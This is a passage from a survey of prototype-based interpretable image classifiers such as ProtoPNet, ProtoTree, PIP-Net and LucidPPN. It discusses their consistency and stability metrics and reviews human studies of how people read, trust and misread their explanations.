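Huang and colleagues conclude that most of ProtoPNet's prototypes are not interpretable, and that more accurate models generally have better prototypes. The table supports the second conclusion across architectures, but ProtoTree's other results don't fit it well. ProtoTree's accuracy rose 12 points with the bird backbone its creators used, but its consistency rose only to 16.4% and its stability fell to 18.4%.

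ProtoTree's scores are probably too low. Consistency depends on a prototype's class, but a ProtoTree prototype belongs to a node that many classes pass through. When a prototype is absent from a photograph, its closest patch is largely arbitrary, so a little noise can easily move the box. Stability is also strict for every model, since a box that shifts slightly and takes in one more part counts as a failure. Both scores also rely on the enlarged similarity map, so its location errors affect them.

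*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports scores 9.4 points higher for consistency and 12 points higher for stability than earlier models with the same backbone. *Tell me why* (2025) applies both scores to the generated FunnyBirds images, where the exact position of each part is known.

Purity, the measure used in the PIP-Net paper, is less strict than consistency. It considers only the ten training patches closest to a prototype and counts how many show the same body part. A prototype can therefore be pure but inconsistent if its best matches are all heads while its weaker matches on new photographs include wings and branches. Consistency is closer to what happens when the model uses the prototype, since purity describes only the pictures a reader sees when studying it.

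None of these measures identifies which property causes a match. The prototype with the red feet could match feet every time, even when noise is added, and readers could still wrongly believe that it detects webbing.

### Whether the measures agree

Schlinge and colleagues applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image collections, using the same backbone and a 7 by 7 grid for all three. PIP-Net did best overall. It was the most accurate on every collection, its prototypes responded to the most clearly separated features, and slight changes to a photograph's brightness, color and sharpness moved its matches the least. The ranking of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool depended on the images. ProtoPool did worst on birds, with 67.3% accuracy against ProtoPNet's 70.2%, but was more stable than ProtoPNet on two sets of animal photographs.

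A model that is simple by one measure is often not simple by another. In the table below, a prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the photograph. NICO is a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, and Schlinge and colleagues used only its ten animal classes.

| Model | Prototypes in use, CUB | Active per photograph, CUB | Active per photograph, NICO |
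|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 1,348 | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 168 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 858 | 68 | 71 |

ProtoPool has the smallest set of prototypes on birds, but PIP-Net activates fewer prototypes per photograph. On NICO, PIP-Net activates the most, partly because it starts with 2,048 prototypes on every dataset and the other two start with 50.

Other measures also conflict. ProtoPNet's matches fell on the background less often than those of the two models that share prototypes between classes, although ProtoPNet did poorly on most other measures of prototype quality. Small alterations sometimes changed ProtoPool's predicted class without changing its prototypes' order of importance. PIP-Net's prototypes scored much better on purity than on consistency, which was low for all three models.

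That last result depends partly on a change of definition. Schlinge and colleagues' printed formula averages a prototype's coverage over the body parts, rather than testing whether the prototype keeps to one part. If the average includes all of them, a prototype that always landed on the bill alone would score poorly, and one whose box took in the whole bird would score well. Their models were also 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on birds and cars than the published versions, and PIP-Net normally uses a finer grid of 28 by 28 cells. The ranking is therefore only a guide to how the designs behave under shared and imperfect conditions.

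### Training on altered photographs

An obvious remedy for unstable matches is to include altered photographs in the training. Hoffmann and colleagues tried this against both of their experiments. Training on deliberately perturbed photographs made matches much harder to move, but it also substantially reduced accuracy. With ResNet-18, the success rate of attempts to move a match fell from 99.5% to 34.0%, and accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%.

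The remedy for compression affected accuracy much less. Each training photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species, so the traces of compression no longer carried information about the class. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was between 76% and 78%, within two points of ordinary training. The scores became less erratic, although some differences between compressed and uncompressed photographs remained.

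PIP-Net's training includes a similar remedy, rewarding the model for assigning two altered views of a patch to the same prototype. This probably explains PIP-Net's good stability in Schlinge and colleagues' comparison, but the training protects only against the kinds of change it covers. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) reports that randomly rotating all the hues in a photograph, with brightness held constant, reduced PIP-Net's accuracy on CUB from 83.9% to 53.0%. PIP-Net's explanations had shown birds' heads and wings without indicating how much the model relied on their color.

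### Showing more patches, or separating color from shape

A single training patch can be interpreted in many ways, and several patches can rule some of them out. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, changed how prototype models learn so that a group of training patches represents each prototype, with accuracy comparable to that of the original models. If the patches show a wing, a throat and a tail in the same shade of blue, the reader can conclude that the blue matters. But a group helps only to the extent that its patches differ. Ten patches of red webbed feet are as ambiguous as one. Pach and colleagues also object that every added patch still mixes color, shape and texture.

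LucidPPN separates color from other visual features before comparing an image with its prototypes. One branch receives a grayscale version of the photograph, so it can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives a very coarse color version and processes each pixel alone, so it can't detect shapes. Each branch produces a similarity map for each prototype, and the model multiplies the two maps cell by cell. If a head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for color, the combined score is 0.18, and the display can show that only the color matched poorly. Training also ties each prototype to a region such as the head or belly, so readers can compare the same part across species.

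| Model | CUB | CUB with rotated hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's grey branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Color raised LucidPPN's accuracy on birds by less than two percentage points, but false colors lowered it by ten. LucidPPN multiplies the outputs of its color and grey branches, so a wrong color can spoil a match that the grey branch got right. On Stanford Cars, the grey branch alone was as accurate as the full model, as one would expect, since the same car comes in many colors.

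In a study with 60 online workers, those who saw LucidPPN's explanations identified the model's choice between two species 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw PIP-Net's and 50% for guessing. This is a modest gain. The grey branch still mixes shape with texture, so LucidPPN can show whether the webbed feet matched because they were red, but if colour was not the reason, it cannot show whether the webbing or the skin texture mattered.

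Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. These models first predict named concepts, such as "red throat", and then use them to choose the class. Swapping a named concept for a car part would contradict its label. The models require labelled concepts or an automatic way to produce them, and Baniecki and Biecek did not test whether a hidden marker could also deceive such a model.

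### One misread test on a path

In ProtoPNet, misreading a prototype distorts the reader's understanding of one term in a long sum, but in a tree it can lead the reader down the wrong branch. Suppose a ProtoTree node contained the prototype with the webbed feet. A reader who took it for a test of webbing would expect a bird with grey webbed feet to take the "present" branch and a bird with red, unwebbed feet to take the "absent" branch. If the node responded mainly to red, as the label suggests, the tree would favor the opposite branch in both cases, and the reader would go on to examine prototypes that had little to do with the prediction.

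As in the question trees, errors accumulate along a path. If a reader chooses the right branch nine times out of ten and the errors are independent, they would follow eight steps correctly only 43% of the time. Unlike the soft tree, the reader has no protection against one wrong turn. Mistakes near the root lead furthest from the right leaf, and that is also where Nauta and colleagues found ProtoTree's prototypes least clear.

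If a display marks each prototype as present or absent, the reader can follow the model's path but may still give the wrong reason for it. For example, the reader may think a prototype represents webbed feet when the model is matching their red color. The reader can notice the mistake when the display marks the prototype as absent from a bird that clearly has webbed feet, but not when the bird's feet are both red and webbed, because both interpretations then fit the display.

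ProtoTree chooses each branch by the strength of the best match, regardless of where in the image that match is. If faint pixel noise moved a match from the head to the stomach without changing its strength, the path and its labels would stay the same, and only the boxes in the photograph would look wrong.

Nauta and colleagues suggest explaining unclear prototypes in a ProtoTree by stating whether color or shape mattered most, or by showing a cluster of patches. The published color and shape labels would need some adaptation, because a change at a node alters the greedy path only if the photograph switches branches. For example, shifting the hue might increase a patch's distance from the prototype from 0.05 to 0.40, which would lower the weight of the "present" branch from 0.95 to 0.67 but leave the path unchanged. An increase from 0.60 to 0.75 would lower the weight less, from 0.55 to 0.47,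 but would switch the path from the "present" branch to the "absent" one.

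## Studies of how people read these explanations

Researchers have run several studies of how people read prototype models, but only one asked people to use a ProtoTree as a tree.

### Two tasks with the class names hidden

That study is one of 19 that Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran for *HIVE*, each with 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with BagNet and Grad-CAM, two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap. BagNet produces its heatmap as part of computing the prediction. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that marks the regions that contributed most to a class's score.

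Kim and colleagues used all four methods to explain predictions on CUB, because most people can't tell its 200 bird species apart. They also hid the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanation instead of what they knew about birds. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

In the agreement task, participants saw the explanation for one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they tried to pick the right class from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

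| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right class chosen from four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, and with ProtoTree they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. The last row covers only photographs for which the model chose the right class.

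### Following the tree and judging its tests

In pilot studies, the full ProtoTree overwhelmed participants, so Kim and colleagues shortened the distinction task. Participants saw the model's decisions for every node except the last two. They then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph, and their answers led to one of four classes.

Readers reached the right class 33.8% of the time. If both nodes were equally hard and the errors were independent, they chose the right branch about 58% of the time at each node, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, a reader would follow an eight-step path without a mistake about once in 77 attempts.

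The participants could follow a decision tree. Before the task, they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree with two levels. They had trouble with the tests at the tree's nodes. Their ratings of how similar a prototype was to the matching part of the photograph had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. To follow a path, a reader needs to see what the model counts as "present" as well as know where the "present" and "absent" branches lead.

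In another version of the agreement task, participants picked the first step in the model's explanation that they disagreed with. This suits a tree better than rating each match separately, because one wrong step is enough to make the whole path wrong. Accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 53.6% in the original version, and neither was reliably better than chance.

Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's ratings and ProtoPNet's scores either. This result is less informative, because the reported p-values match a calculation on about ten data points. A test on so few points could easily miss a moderate relationship.

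### How much the ranking of methods means

ProtoTree came last in the distinction task and Grad-CAM came first, but the task differed too much between methods for a fair ranking. Grad-CAM users compared four finished heatmaps side by side, while ProtoTree users made two yes-or-no judgments about image patches. ProtoPNet users saw a simplified display without the model's similarity scores or weights.

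The tree was also unusually large. Kim and colleagues describe it as having 511 nodes, whereas Nauta and colleagues pruned theirs to about 202 without losing accuracy. Pruning hardly shortens a path, but it does affect the last two nodes, which are the ones participants had to judge. In Nauta and colleagues' trees, pruning removed more than half of the leaves, leaving an average of about 1.6 in each group of four at the bottom. If the study used an unpruned tree, some of the prototypes that participants judged may have led to leaves that the model barely used.

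The shortened task could also have made ProtoTree look better than it is, because participants never had to judge the nodes near the root, where Nauta and colleagues found the prototypes least clear.

The methods rank differently on the agreement task. People believed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, by 19.6 percentage points with ProtoPNet and 18.0 with BagNet, but by only 5.2 with Grad-CAM and 3.2 with ProtoTree. Grad-CAM was clearly the best at helping people pick one class from four, but it was nearly as poor as ProtoTree at helping them spot wrong predictions.

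When the model misclassified a bird, participants shown Grad-CAM heatmaps identified the class the model had predicted 53.6% of the time, but the true class only 26.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The heatmaps seem to have helped people recognize the model's prediction, which is the right answer only when the model is right. Kim and colleagues did not run this comparison for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

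The evidence that ProtoTree is harder to use than the other methods is therefore weak. There is better evidence that people's similarity judgments differ from the model's, and that finding doesn't depend on the comparison between methods.

### Objections to the study

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticize this design for covering only two prototype models and one collection of images. They also consider ratings on a fine scale unreliable, because people may disagree about what each option means. Such disagreement could have weakened the correlation between people's ratings and the models' scores, but it doesn't affect the distinction task, in which people chose a class or a branch.

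Their objection to the rectangular crops is stronger. A rectangle can cover much more than the region that matched, so people may have compared the wrong things. The deletion experiments by Xu-Darme and colleagues support this concern, since the region in ProtoTree's standard display was hardly better than random pixels at explaining its score. The correlation of 0.06 may therefore reflect a misleading picture as well as a strange measure of similarity. Either problem can mislead a reader who has only the picture, but a better display could fix the first.

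Davoodi and colleagues also object that the ProtoPNet display grouped the prototypes by class and hid the scores the model uses to decide. This is a fair criticism of the ProtoPNet result. Their objection that the participants weren't familiar with 200 bird species is less convincing, since the tasks were meant for people without that knowledge.

### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues then ran their own experiments on Mechanical Turk. They compared six prototype models on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the strongest part of the similarity map. Participants first had to pass a qualification test without a mistake, and two of every ten questions had known answers to catch careless responses.

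The experiments separated three things that a reader needs:

- **A recognizable prototype.** Participants saw two prototypes at a time and said whether one, both or neither marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject.
- **A visible match.** Participants saw two pairs, each with a prototype and its match in a new photograph, and said which pairs showed similar things.
- **A predictable decision.** Participants saw ten matches, each with a confidence level and one or more numbers standing for classes, and guessed which class the model had chosen.

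| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match judged similar | Model's class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

ProtoTree's prototypes were among the best, but participants judged only about a third of its matches similar. A person could therefore approve of nearly every prototype in a tree and still be puzzled by most of the comparisons it makes. The figure for matches needs careful interpretation because a tree also uses the absence of prototypes from an image, and the closest patch to an absent prototype should look different from it. Davoodi and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by choosing the most important prototypes for each prediction. The other models don't use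 absence in this way, and participants still judged fewer than half of each model's matches similar.

They suggest that the training goal explains the poor matches. A photograph only has to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to the others, even if it doesn't closely resemble any of them. TesNet, for example, classified the seven animal groups with about 88% accuracy using one prototype per group, although its matches showed very little similarity.

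The high scores in the last column show less than they seem to. Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes gave the same class as the whole model. Participants also saw a class number beside every match, so they could often find the answer by counting these numbers without comparing pictures. The scores show that people understand how most of these models combine evidence, much as the example tree showed that people understand branching. ProtoPool did worst because each of its prototypes supports several classes.

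Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of this last experiment. They considered the earlier tasks adequate for trees and cited them as evidence that people can interpret the tree structure. But the tasks showed this only for the simple example tree, and people who worked with actual ProtoTree nodes did little better than chance.

### Letting people repair a prototype

In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) asked people to improve the prototypes of a PIP-Net, some of which respond to two different things, such as a bird's head and its wing. In their method, YoursProtoP, a person sorts example patches into "concept A", "concept B" and "something else". The program then copies the prototype and trains each copy on one of the two concepts, with the backbone frozen.

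The study had 54 participants, 18 for each of three image collections. Each participant judged ten prototypes, sorted the patches of any that seemed inconsistent, and said whether the results were more consistent than before.

| Images | Judged inconsistent | More consistent after the split | Agreement between participants on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
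| Oxford Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

A program selected the ten prototypes whose patches fell into the most clearly separated groups, so the first column shows that people usually agreed with the program that these prototypes were mixed. It doesn't show that people would find nine in ten of all prototypes inconsistent. The improvement is also hard to interpret because participants rated the outcome of their own sorting, and no other group rated prototypes split at random.

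The work took about 100 decisions and six to ten minutes on average, which is little effort for ten clearer prototypes. But participants agreed on only half of their sorting decisions for the pets, so a split that makes sense to one person may not help another. Michalski and colleagues suggest that some of these prototypes mixed more than two concepts. They did not test whether the new prototypes helped anyone predict the model's behavior or notice its mistakes.

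### Choosing the explanation that fits the photograph

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, how to illustrate a classifier when its training photographs are confidential. It takes an ordinary trained network and uses an image generator to make new pictures that strongly activate the network's internal features. These pictures serve as prototypes that explain the network post hoc.

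Volunteers, whose number the paper does not give, filled in an online questionnaire with three photographs from ImageNet and three from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They rated how similar the prototypes were to the photograph and how well each set of prototypes fitted together. They also chose between explanations based on the classes the network responded to most strongly and ones based on random classes. On ImageNet, they chose the explanation based on the strongest classes 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper lists 57% and 59% for EPIC and InfoDisent, two earlier methods that take their prototypes from real photographs. Accuracy was lower on CUB.

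Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they explained the image, with 1 as the best rank. ProDG came out slightly ahead with an average of 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95, while EPIC came last at 2.20. The paper describes the two smaller gaps as significant and the largest as not significant, which can't be right because the test compares every gap with the same threshold. Most likely, only ProDG and EPIC differed significantly.

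These questions measure plausibility, and Borycki and colleagues had no question that tested faithfulness.

### Predicting where a prototype will match

Asking people to apply a prototype to a new photograph is a better test of understanding. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 participants. The method learns a shared set of visual concepts from a frozen backbone without class labels, and assigns every location in an image to exactly one concept.

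Participants saw the patches that best represented one concept, then a new photograph with four marked regions. They had to choose the region that the model assigned to that concept, or "none of the above". Each person answered 21 such questions, seven for each method. CFM, the third method, uses a model trained on images and text to name its concepts.

| Method | All images | CUB | Stanford Cars | PartImageNet |
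|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |

People scored well above 25%, the most that guessing would give, with all three methods, so they learn something from a group of patches. DisParQ's advantage may come partly from the fact that its regions can't overlap, which may make them easier to tell apart.

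The same participants also rated how consistently each concept showed one visual feature, but these ratings predicted their performance poorly. On birds, they rated DisParQ's concepts significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but located them only 1.4 percentage points more often, which wasn't a significant difference. On PartImageNet, which contains animals, vehicles and other objects, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, yet they located DisParQ's concepts 16 percentage points more often than PIP-Net's. Studies that collect only ratings, such as the one on splitting prototypes, could therefore miss a real improvement or report one that doesn't help people apply the prototype.

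Pardyl and colleagues tested one concept at a time. A ProtoTree reader must also decide whether any region matches well enough to count as "present". The tree's path depends on this decision, which is harder than choosing the best of four regions.

### Faithful explanations in front of people

IsoPartFormer allows a more direct comparison between faithfulness and usefulness, because its reported contributions predict the effect of removing a part far better than those of earlier models. If a lack of faithfulness were the main obstacle for readers, they should do much better with IsoPartFormer.

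Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 33 participants each used four methods on bird photographs. The researchers adapted the agreement and distinction tasks from Kim and colleagues and asked three questions per method in each task. In the distinction task, participants chose the true species from four explanations, and the researchers also counted how often that choice matched the model's prediction.

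| Method | True species chosen | True species chosen when the model was right | Choice matched the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |

IsoPartFormer came first in every column, but its lead was small. Each method received 99 answers, so its 43.4% is 43 correct choices, compared with 40 for Grad-CAM and 39 for ProtoViT. Neither difference was significant. The difference from PDiscoFormer was significant at p = 0.02, but this value was not corrected for multiple comparisons. A standard correction multiplies it by three, the number of comparisons in this task, which gives 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

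In the agreement task, people judged 64.6% of predictions correctly with Grad-CAM and 53.4% with IsoPartFormer, averaged over right and wrong predictions, where 50% is chance. The pilot shows that a very large gain in faithfulness does not necessarily produce an obvious gain for readers, but it is too small to rule out a real benefit from faithful explanations. A larger study is under way.

The pilot gives another reason to distrust rankings of methods. When the model was right, people using Grad-CAM on bird photographs chose the true species 71.2% of the time in Kim and colleagues' study but 49.0% of the time in the pilot. The studies used different networks, photographs and displays, and these details can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

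### Over-trust

People who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already assume. A display that presents two parts as similar encourages people to find a resemblance.

Suppose a ProtoTree is right on 82.2% of photographs, as in Nauta and colleagues' test on CUB, and a reader accepts 66.0% of its right predictions and 62.8% of its wrong ones. About 82.9% of the accepted predictions would then be right, so the reader would have rejected more than a third of the predictions and gained less than one percentage point in accuracy. The same rough calculation for ProtoPNet gives an improvement from 79.2% to about 83.9%. Both results assume that people would accept right and wrong predictions at the same rates if they saw a realistic mix of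 the two.

Tomczyk and colleagues observed an even stronger effect with PDiscoFormer, whose explanations use colored regions and a heatmap. Participants judged 76.8% of its predictions to be correct. They accepted 77.6% of the correct predictions but identified only 24.0% of the wrong ones.

People may not notice that an explanation isn't helping them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 after reading about it and 3.8 after the task. The rating fell to 3.5 once they learned how well they had done, and several said they had expected a better result. They still valued the explanations. They would choose a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

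These results don't show that explanations cause the trust. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group that judged predictions without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. Some participants may have trusted the predictions because they assume a computer is usually right.

### Whole paths and expert readers

The studies used different tasks, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. The table lists what each task measures and how much of the model's reasoning participants had to judge.

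| Study | Main tasks | What they measure | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Rate confidence; find the right class | Trust; detecting errors; predicting the model | One or four explanations; for ProtoTree, also the last two nodes |
| Davoodi and colleagues | Judge prototypes and matches; guess the class | Plausibility; predicting the model | Single prototypes and matches; lists of ten |
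| Michalski and colleagues | Sort patches and rate the result | Perceived consistency | Single prototypes |
| Borycki and colleagues | Rate, rank and choose explanations | Preference; fit with the photograph | Sets of generated pictures |
| Pardyl and colleagues | Rate consistency; find the matching region | Perceived consistency; predicting a match | Single concepts |
| Tomczyk and colleagues | Rate confidence; find the true species | Trust; detecting errors; predicting the model | One or four explanations |

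No study had people follow a ProtoTree from root to leaf by judging every prototype themselves. In the closest task, participants looked for the first step they disagreed with, but they could see the model's answer at each node and only had to accept or reject it. The recent studies didn't include a neural decision tree, so the direct evidence on how people read one still comes from a single set of experiments with a 2021 model.

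None of the six studies recruited domain experts. Most took their participants from online platforms, and Tomczyk and colleagues told participants in their pilot that they needed no knowledge of birds. Experts might do better, because an ornithologist could recognize an eye stripe in a patch that looks like a dark smudge to other readers. But experts might also supply a sensible reason that the model never used. Kim and colleagues consider expert studies the better test, and would like to know which method bird experts would choose for identifying species. Such a study would need a comparison group without explanations, since an expert may recognize the bird before looking at any prototype.
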